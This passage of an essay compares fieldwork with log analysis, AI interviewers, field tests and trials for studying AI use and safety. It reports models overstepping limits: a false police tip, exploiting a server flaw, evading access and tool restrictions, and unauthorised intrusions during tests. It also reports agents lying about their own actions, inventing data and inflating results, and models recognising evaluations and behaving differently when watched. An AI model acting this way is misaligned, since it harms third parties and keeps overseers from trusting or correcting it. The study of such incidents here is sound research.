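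The minimum group size in the third step can hide rare behaviour, though. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, gives 50 conversations as an example of that minimum. In a study of 250,000 conversations, it would hide anything that came up in fewer than one in 5,000, unless a larger group included it and that group's summary mentioned it. So this kind of analysis, much like fieldwork, is good at finding common behaviour and poor at finding rare behaviour. A company has to use other tools to search for individual dangerous requests.

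### What outsiders found in Claude's logs

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Each group analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic could check the results for accuracy, for private or confidential information, and for anything that could help people break its rules, but it had no other say over the findings.

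Researchers at a Stanford laboratory found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. The Stanford researchers also found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude wrote.

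The finding is relevant to safety because AI's mistakes matter more if people rely on it this often for consequential work. But Claude itself judged which tasks were consequential, and the record ends when the person closes the window. It doesn't show whether someone who asked Claude about signing a contract signed it that afternoon or phoned a lawyer first.

Researchers at Oxford found that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. These are correlations, so Claude's warmth may have made people more positive, or the reverse.

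METR compared how long Claude Code users spent on their tasks with Claude's estimates of how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. Its early results suggest that newer models save more time. METR also found that Claude's estimates correlated with known times from an earlier study of developers. That is encouraging but doesn't show that the estimated savings are accurate, since the programmers who misjudged AI's effect in METR's first trial also made estimates that correlated with the actual times. If Claude's estimates were all 50% too high, they would correlate perfectly with the true times and still exaggerate the time saved.

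The outside researchers couldn't read individual conversations to check whether Claude had classified them sensibly. Anthropic says that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch. Its own staff rewrite their questions over several weeks to avoid them. The outside researchers had to test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and some that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's users. Anthropic also found that the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, so the $48.81 is only a small part of what a careful study costs. An ethnographer's categories can be just as bad, but she can go back the next day and ask people what they meant.

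### A transcript nobody noticed

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's job was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On the police page, it filled in the form and indicated that it might have information. The website marked the tip as spam and didn't forward it to the police.

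CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened. If so, most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew there was something to report. The police also had a record of the submission, which they found among their tips as soon as they looked.

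Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Besides submitting sensitive forms on real websites, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its page-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. They still show how a company can hold a complete record of an event without anyone knowing that it happened.

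More serious incidents had the same problem. Over the summer, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found these transcripts in August, partly because they were gathering material to share with METR, an outside organisation.

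Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as severe as the four. A person reading one transcript a minute, 40 hours a week, would need more than 70 years to read the 9.2 million, so some automatic reading is unavoidable.

But someone has to decide what an automatic search looks for. Internet access was a warning sign in the cybersecurity tests because Claude wasn't supposed to have any, but it wouldn't have been one in the Philadelphia case, where the task involved using web pages. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks a model, ends its task and alerts a person when the model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets online. This is a sensible safeguard, but it might miss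 a model that fills in a form on a website it is allowed to visit.

An ethnographer would very probably not have come across the Philadelphia transcript either. She could have found out whether anyone was responsible for reading transcripts of that kind, and whether staff thought the task too dull to check. She might also have had a chance of spotting the cause of the cybersecurity incidents, which was partly social. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Someone who spent time with both groups might have heard them describe the same set-up differently, though she would have needed enough technical knowledge to realise that the difference mattered.

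### Eighty thousand interviews in a week

Logs also can't show what happens after a conversation. In its June 2026 report on AI and the economy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside people's sessions, and added a survey. It had already built Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that conducts interviews, and first tried it on 1,250 professionals.

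The much larger study that followed, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, came out in March 2026. For one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part. It collected 80,508 interviews from 159 countries in 70 languages. If each had taken 20 minutes, one human interviewer would have needed about 13 years of full-time work.

The interviewer asked what people would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and how AI's development might conflict with their values. It then chose follow-up questions based on the answers, which is an improvement on a questionnaire. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they talked about their families. One Colombian office worker said AI had let them cook with their mother on a Tuesday instead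 of finishing tasks.

Claude also did most of the analysis. It categorized each person's answers under one main wish and any number of concerns, and picked out quotations, which staff checked for identifying details. The most common wish, at 19%, was to do better work by leaving routine tasks to AI. 27% of people worried about unreliable answers and 22% about jobs and the economy. About 7% mentioned AI escaping control or threatening human survival.

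These people were active Claude users who had chosen to take part, so they probably like AI more than most people do. Anthropic acknowledges this, and also that asking about hopes before fears may have affected the answers. Of these users, 67% viewed AI positively. In a separate study of the American public, Anthropic found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The results don't conflict, because the questions were different, but the first study left out people who don't use Claude.

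The interviews also rely on self-report, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. Of the people who mentioned that AI helps with learning, 91% said they had experienced this in some way. Of those who worried that it weakens people's thinking, only 46% said they had seen it happen. Anthropic concludes that the benefits are better grounded in experience. But people notice when they learn something, and may not notice when they gradually get worse at thinking for themselves. Educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average person to have witnessed this decline, presumably in their students, and perhaps because it is easier to see in someone else.

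Flattery is even harder to study by asking people. About 11% of interviewees worried that AI is too agreeable, including an American who said Claude had encouraged a mistaken view of their family's problems. That person had recognized the mistake, but someone who still believed the flattery might have told the interviewer that Claude was perceptive.

People may also hold back because the interviewer belongs to the company they are discussing. Anthropic says it has collected account data along with the answers in interviews since 23 March 2026, so someone running a romance scam is unlikely to admit it. But some people may find a machine easier to talk to. One graduate student had told Claude things they couldn't tell their partner. The account data could in principle also let researchers test the say-do gap on a very large scale, by comparing what people say about their use of Claude with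 what they do on it, but this would need clear consent from the people involved.

### Testing AI on real users

In a field test, people use a system for realistic tasks while researchers record what happens. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced such a programme, ARIA, in 2024. ARIA has three levels of testing. The first checks whether an application can do what its makers claim. In the second, people try to make it misbehave, and in the third, people use it as they normally would. A pilot tried this on a few invented tasks, one of which required the application to discuss television programmes without giving away the plot.

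A field test can show whether users misunderstand an answer or believe a wrong one, which testing the model alone can't. Waters suggests in *Human Subjects Research* that it should also check whether people are more productive "or just busier". But a participant who talks to a chatbot about television for an hour has no deadline or manager, so a field test is closer to real use than a benchmark is, but doesn't reproduce an ordinary working day.

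A randomised trial is better than fieldwork for establishing cause. Sweden's MASAI trial, for example, tested AI within ordinary breast screening. Kristina Lång and colleagues published its first results in 2023, covering about 80,000 women. Half had the usual screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. For the other half, AI sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and it marked suspicious areas. The radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

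The fieldworkers at Urbanside couldn't tell whether ignoring the AI had harmed anyone. The Swedish trial gives a much better idea of whether AI can help with breast screening, though finding more cancers isn't purely good, because some would never have caused trouble. But if another country copied the system and got worse results, the trial's figures wouldn't explain why. Someone would have to go and see what its radiologists were doing with the AI's marks.

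Trials also need many similar cases and a countable outcome. An AI company can easily randomise a feature of its own product and use its logs to measure what people do next. But nobody can randomly assign a dozen frontier labs to have either a bold or a timid safety team and then compare the number of catastrophes in each group.

### Which method for which question?

| | Fieldwork | Log analysis | AI interviews | Field tests | Randomised trials |
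|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | One or a few sites | Millions of conversations | Tens of thousands of people | Usually dozens or hundreds of people | Dozens to tens of thousands |
| Cost | A salary for months or years | Very low for computing, more for staff and privacy review | Low per interview | Moderate | Often high |
| Speed | Months or years | Hours to run, weeks or months to do well | Days to collect, longer to analyse | Weeks or months | Months or years, but days for a small product change |
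| Access to intentions | Good, if people trust the fieldworker | Only what people type | What people are willing and able to say | Some, if researchers ask afterwards | Little |
| Events off the platform | Whatever happens in front of the fieldworker | None | What people remember | Only those in the test | Only the outcomes that researchers chose |
| Establishing cause | Suggests explanations | Weak without an experiment | Weak | Weak without a comparison group | Strong |

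Fieldwork is weaker on scale, cost and speed, and at establishing what causes what. It is still the best way to see what happens off the platform, and to compare the reasons people give with what they do. These advantages matter most at the start of a project, when nobody yet knows what to measure.

The breast radiologists at Urbanside glanced at the AI's marks and moved on. Once a fieldworker has noticed this, the hospital could log how often a radiologist enlarges a marked area before dismissing it. The fieldworker should check this measure against a few days of observation, because an experienced radiologist may recognise a harmless spot without enlarging it. If the measure is reliable, researchers could use the logs to compare 20 hospitals for less than it costs to keep a fieldworker at one. A trial could then reduce false alarms for a random half of the radiologists and count how many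 planted errors each half catches.

Reva Schwartz, who led ARIA at NIST, recommends a similar order in *Shifting the AI Evaluation Lens*. To study over-reliance on AI, for example, evaluators would first watch users in several rounds of field tests, then use what they saw to define over-reliance properly, and only then measure it on a large scale. Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, also want exploratory methods first and benchmarks once it is clear what needs testing. They run organisations that carry out this kind of evaluation, so they have an interest in the answer, but their argument is sound.

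They also warn that a measure stops working once people aim for it. If the radiologists learn that the hospital counts enlargements, some may start to click on every mark without looking any more closely. The count would rise, and someone would have to watch them again to find out why.

Logs can also come first and suggest where to do fieldwork. The Stanford researchers found that people were most likely to bring consequential work to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal and financial questions. A fieldworker could spend a few months at a free legal advice centre and find out what people had done with Claude's answers before they came in, which the logs can't show. She would meet only those who eventually sought human help.

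Some findings don't need the second stage. If a fieldworker sees one executive repeatedly overrule a lab's safety team, the lab can act without knowing how common this is elsewhere.

### Can a model analyse the field notes?

A fieldworker who writes 2,000 words a day has nearly half a million words of notes after a working year. A language model can search them in minutes for every delayed safety review or objection by an engineer. It could also help counter a fieldworker's tendency to notice only what fits her theory. For example, she could give the model her account of who leads the group and ask for every passage that counts against it.

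She would still have to check the model's work, as researchers found when they had a model sort posts from cybercrime forums. She could label a few hundred passages by hand before seeing the model's labels, then compare the two sets. The model also can't find anything she didn't write down, such as an awkward silence.

Deana Kotiga, a researcher formerly on the ethnography team at the polling company Ipsos, uses language models every day to organise messy notes and produce outlines. But she argues that they are bad at ethnography because they turn half-formed ideas into tidy conclusions too early, and because they fill silences that a good fieldworker would leave while the other person decides whether to trust her.

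The first complaint seems right, and it's a good reason not to ask a model what the notes mean while fieldwork is under way. Kotiga's claim that no future model will overcome these limits is less convincing. She offers no test of it, and she was more optimistic in an earlier book chapter. The 80,508 interviews also suggest that plenty of people will confide in a machine, although the interviews captured only what people chose to say and not how they behaved at work.

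Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle. A fieldworker who studies a frontier lab and uploads her notes to that lab's own model would be sending her informants' complaints to their employer's computers, whatever the privacy policy says about who may read them. Kotiga could use a private model that Ipsos kept behind its own firewall. A fieldworker without such an employer could run an open model on her own computer. That model may be less capable, but the lab wouldn't receive her notes.

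## Where does the comparison with a neighbourhood or an institution break down?

Whyte's corner boys lived in one district, changed slowly and did the activities he observed, such as bowling, themselves. An AI model runs in many places at once, a newer version may replace it within months, and it increasingly does the work that a fieldworker would have watched people do. This makes fieldwork on AI harder, but researchers can also do some things with a model that Whyte could not have done with the corner boys.

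### Can a model be an informant?

Some AI agents seem able to explain their group from the inside, as Doc did for Whyte. The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, gives agents from several companies a computer each, a shared group chat and goals such as raising money for charity. It started with four agents working two hours a day and now has 27 working eight hours a day. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes following the Village as an outside observer and calls it "closer to a field site" than a benchmark. One agent, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote that its memory "preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle". This was a fair description of the Village, where agents regularly had to condense their notes and then work from the shorter version.

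Other agents gave wrong accounts of their own actions. In one game, each agent secretly rolled a die to find out whether it had to sabotage the others that day. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the public chat that it was a saboteur, then denied doing so. When another agent produced the logs, Sonnet insisted that the others had confused its private memory with the chat. By the end of the day the group doubted its own records, and the agent that had first noticed the confession had apologised.

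Human informants also misremember and lie, so fieldworkers already know to check what they hear. The harder problem is that a company trains a model's answers, including those about the model itself. If a factory owner had coached every worker on how to describe the job, and they all said they liked it, a visitor would learn mainly about the coaching.

A researcher can also do without informants. In 2019 Iyad Rahwan and colleagues argued in Nature for a science of "machine behaviour", which would study AI systems much as biologists study animals, by watching what they do alone, in groups and among people. More recently, *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) compared talk about absent third parties on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, with similar talk on PTT, a large Taiwanese forum for humans. Such gossip is easier to count than to understand, because people can lose friends or jobs over it and it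 isn't obvious what an agent could lose.

### When friends treat an agent as one of them

Leonardo Borges, a software developer in Sydney, built a personal agent called Liv on top of Claude and added it to nine of his group chats. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes Liv's two months in these chats, based on about 16,000 messages, some from before Liv arrived, and written answers from 12 group members. One friend was hurt that Liv hadn't reacted to a photo of her baby. Another checked that Liv was "okay" after a service outage. None of the 12 called it just a tool, and three went on to build their own agents.

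Whyte judged a man's standing by whether the others acted on his proposals, and a fieldworker could apply this test to Liv without deciding whether it has feelings. Liv arranged lunches, chose venues and made bookings, and people turned up. But they couldn't tell whether a suggestion came from Liv or from Borges, who might have asked for it privately. A fieldworker who recorded only who proposed what would credit Liv with influence that was partly Borges's.

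By the same test, OpenAI's model o3 once led the AI Village. According to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and the other agents spent more than eight hours on a list that didn't exist. The organisers eventually removed o3, but they can bring back a removed agent with its memory intact, which nobody could do for Doc when his friends decided he had sold out.

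The evidence about Liv has serious weaknesses, most of which Borges and Gill admit. Borges built the agent, sells a service based on it, and classified the messages alone. People who disliked Liv may have left the groups or ignored the questions. The study shows that friends can come to treat an agent as a member of the group, but it doesn't show how often they would.

It also raises a problem earlier fieldworkers didn't have. The members had agreed to Liv being in the chat, but they hadn't understood that it could store their messages and pictures in files belonging to Borges. Borges and Gill argue that agreeing to an agent's presence is different from agreeing to what it does with the conversation. Liv's memory was in effect a set of field notes on the group, and Borges had to go back and ask everyone's permission to use the messages for research.

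### Running the same day again

Researchers can come close to replaying an event when the participants are agents, whereas nobody could replay the bowling contest of April 1938 to see whether Frank would lose again. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold employees' belongings in a marketplace on Slack without consulting the employees during the bargaining. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. One run decided who got the goods, and the other three were only for study. A pattern that appears in all four runs is less likely to be an accident of who happened to bid first.

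This partly answers the complaint that nobody can repeat an ethnographer's observations, but it only works for the agents. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an earlier experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts and it sold them tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. Anthropic could reset Claudius, but the employees would still remember how to get a discount.

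On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with a restocking worker who didn't exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff, where it supposedly learned that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke to believe it was human. The meeting never took place, but Claudius gave staff this explanation and went back to normal.

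Anthropic still doesn't know what set this off. To find out, it could in principle start many copies of the same model from the notes of that afternoon and change one message at a time. The Village leaves a similar question open, because it runs only one copy of each model, with one memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept recording its own misclicks as faults in the software, and then expected more faults. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy would have developed the same habit. Running ten fresh copies would be a fairly cheap way to find out. A sociologist who wonders whether a gang would have turned out differently under another leader can only look for another gang to compare it with.

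### Can a model get used to an observer?

People often relax once a fieldworker has been around for a few months. A long stay doesn't have this effect on a model without a memory, because it starts each conversation afresh. Newer models are also better at noticing tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rank the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

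A model may recognise a test without acting on that knowledge, just as a nurse may know that a fieldworker is standing behind her and still click past the warning. The evidence on whether models do act on it is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another, of models with downloadable weights, in which such changes had small effects at most. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison of how willing 25 models were to comply with requests when they appeared to be under observation and when they didn't. Only five showed a gap of more than 1%.

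Even a small average effect can matter if it appears in the tests a company relies on. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, which is more worrying. The same paper found that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary prompts in all six models it examined.

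*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) calls the change in models' behaviour a "Synthetic Hawthorne Effect", after the American factory where researchers thought that workers had changed their behaviour because they were being studied. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) argues that the comparison can mislead. A person who is told that nobody is watching may suspect a trick, but the model in that paper's experiment had no representation of an observer, so it had nothing to doubt. This may be right for that experiment, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that models can often infer that they are being tested from how the test is written.

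The comparison is more useful as a warning than as a guide to remedies. A fieldworker can stay longer and try to earn people's trust, whereas researchers testing a model can remove a telltale phrase and rerun the test, or alter the internal activity linked to recognising tests. Li and colleagues report that other researchers have changed safety-relevant behaviour by altering this activity. Researchers can also study real use, where there is no test to recognise.

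A model may mistake a real situation for a test. By late 2025, agents in the Village often assumed that they were in training or an evaluation. Gemini 3 Pro referred to "Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation", although the Village's agents had been sending emails to real people. A model that thinks real customers are invented may be careless with them, so watching it in a real workplace won't by itself show what it would do if it knew they were real.

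### A year in the field, eight months of progress

Fieldwork is slow even where people are willing to talk. Whyte's book came out about seven years after he began. An ethnographer who entered a frontier lab in March 2026 and stayed for a year would still be there now, and would probably publish in 2028.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, illustrates what can change in that time. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that in March humans could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with another that preserved more of its earlier reasoning. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that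 in November the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first to reach 100%, although Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) notes that it also needed a special set-up. A description from March of what models couldn't do would have been badly out of date before the ethnographer had finished her fieldwork.

Many early observations of agents are already out of date. In the Village, o3 regularly abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro published a plea for help because it thought it was trapped. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro didn't repeat these failures. The shop improved too. Lukas Petersson, whose company Andon Labs ran it with Anthropic, says in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that it was doing so well after six months that it became "a bit boring".

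Petersson may be exaggerating slightly. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, published in December 2025, says that newer models had largely stopped losing money but still needed a great deal of human support. Claudius was ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, a type of contract that American law has banned since 1958. It also tried to hire a security guard for less than the minimum wage.

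The second report also contains findings that will probably last longer. One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. Shops run by people have similar rules for similar reasons. Anthropic also noticed that its employees had gradually stopped trying to trick Claudius, because an AI-run shop in the office had started to seem normal. The company had to invite reporters from the Wall Street Journal to test it instead. A better model won't stop people from getting used to the shop, and may make the problem worse by giving them fewer failures to notice. This matters for safety at a lab that counts on its staff to spot strange behaviour in the models they use every day.

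It is harder to say how long findings about groups of agents will last. Kozobarich thinks that more capable models won't automatically make better organisations, because agents treat agreement among themselves as evidence. Committees of clever people do this too, so her worry is reasonable. But several of her examples began with one agent inventing something, such as a document that the others spent a day looking for. If models invent less, their groups will have fewer falsehoods to spread. Researchers could test her view by giving newer agents the same goals and planting a false claim in the chat.

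A fieldworker can make her findings last longer by asking what would have to change for each one to become false. If a new model would be enough, she should name the model and the date and publish quickly, perhaps as a short report from the field. If it would take a change to a deadline, a pay system or a rule about who can delay a release, she has more time. The data scientists at MultiCo, for example, were still blaming the user more than 20 years after Forsythe's engineers did, although the technology was completely different. Such findings can also expire when a company gives the engineers' work to agents.

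### What is there to watch when agents do the work?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is up to 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. A fieldworker in the office that week could have learned why the staff chose the problem and how they decided whether to trust the answer, but she would have missed nearly all the work that produced it.

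Agents that work together usually do so in writing, so they often leave a better record than people who talk in a corridor. Anthropic gave Claudius a boss, another agent called Seymour Cash, and staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night. But agents can write more than a fieldworker can read. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) analyses 100 days of Moltbook, in which 179,062 agents wrote more than 3.1 million posts. Spending ten seconds on each post would take over four years of full-time work, so the researchers had to rely on log analysis.

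Reading transcripts may not count as fieldwork. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) probably comes closest. The researchers kept daily observation logs on agent forums for a month and also operated agents themselves. Moltbook lets humans watch but not post, according to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), so they could take part there only through their agents, which is an unusual form of participation. Kozobarich didn't take part in the Village, but she followed events there as they happened over a long period.

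It seems sensible to call this fieldwork if the researcher is present while things happen and can follow them up outside the record. Otherwise it is the study of documents, which isn't necessarily worse. Diane Vaughan, for example, worked from NASA's archive and explained the Challenger accident better than most people who had been there.

Reading can also reveal things about groups that a test of one model would miss. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) found that different communities on Moltbook sounded alike largely because of which agents took part in which communities, not simply because language models all write in much the same way. Those agents have human owners, who choose their instructions and never appear on the forum. A fieldworker could visit some of the owners and ask what they were trying to achieve.

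The main danger of relying on transcripts is that what an agent wrote may not be what happened. Agents in the Village offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking eligibility for benefits, and received a polite rejection. They began to cite the reply as a sign of interest. By the end they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million people. Someone who read only the later messages might have believed this, though one phone call to Heifer would have shown whether it was true.

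Searching for dishonest intentions doesn't solve this. The Village's organisers reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. But o3 often filled a gap with invented data and later treated the data as real, so there was no intention to find. An agent that Andon Labs set up to buy supplies for a Fortune conference similarly recorded that it had obtained items when it hadn't, and then ordered everything in a rush the night before.

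People who work beside agents often notice such things first. Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona. In the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put Mona's odd purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". A fieldworker who spent a month behind the counter could learn which orders the baristas quietly corrected and which they let through so they could put them on the shelf.

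At a lab, the equivalents are the people who give agents their tasks and approve the results. A few of them may oversee thousands of agents, so each one's habits matter more than an ordinary programmer's once did. A fieldworker could watch how much of an agent's work they read before accepting it, and whether they read less on a Friday afternoon. The company's logs would record only that somebody had clicked "approve", much as the computers at Urbanside could show that a radiologist had opened the AI's results.

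### A field site with a billion people

More than a billion people use AI, and no single street corner or office is typical of them. A team could take up George Marcus's suggestion and follow one model from the lab that trains it to a law firm, a school, a call centre and a hospital ward. Five researchers working at the same time for ten weeks each would do about a year of work in less than three months, which would also help with the problem of pace.

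Following a model has one advantage over following a product such as sugar or coffee. Everyone who uses the same version has the same model, so a fault that a fieldworker notices in the law firm may well exist in the hospital too. This also creates a risk. After Claudius's confusion about being human, Anthropic warned that many agents based on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons. A bad update can reach every hospital ward at once, much faster than habits spread from one ward to another.

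How people treat a model may also depend on the product built around it. Borges had used Claude, ChatGPT and other assistants for years without becoming attached to any of them, but he became attached to Liv, which ran on Claude, because it had a name, a phone number and a place among his friends. A fieldworker therefore shouldn't assume that a lawyer and a teenager are using the same thing just because the same company supplies it.

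The team should choose sites that could prove an explanation wrong. Suppose people at the call centre stop checking the model's answers after a month. If the lawyers and teachers also stop, despite having different bosses and deadlines, the cause probably lies in the model or in how people respond to something that is usually right. If the lawyers keep checking, the team should look at the call centre's targets. To learn what share of a billion users check their answers, a company would still need a survey or its logs. All five researchers could also miss a rare failure.

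Some researchers try to create a site where everyone uses AI. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes residents whose agents wrote 469 public posts and helped to draft a constitution. A matching system found 9,688 possible connections between residents, and 147 of these led to people chatting. The agents invented personal details and credited people with ideas that weren't theirs. Residents could easily correct these errors because they knew one another, which is a good reason to study AI in a place where people meet. But people who join an experimental village are presumably keener on new technology than most people.

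Visiting more sites doesn't do much to help researchers study people who use AI alone. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump or a failing marriage has no colleagues for a fieldworker to watch, and wouldn't ask the question with a stranger in the room. A researcher could ask such people to keep diaries or, with their consent, go through old conversations with them and ask what they did next, but she would be relying on what they chose to tell her, as an interviewer does.
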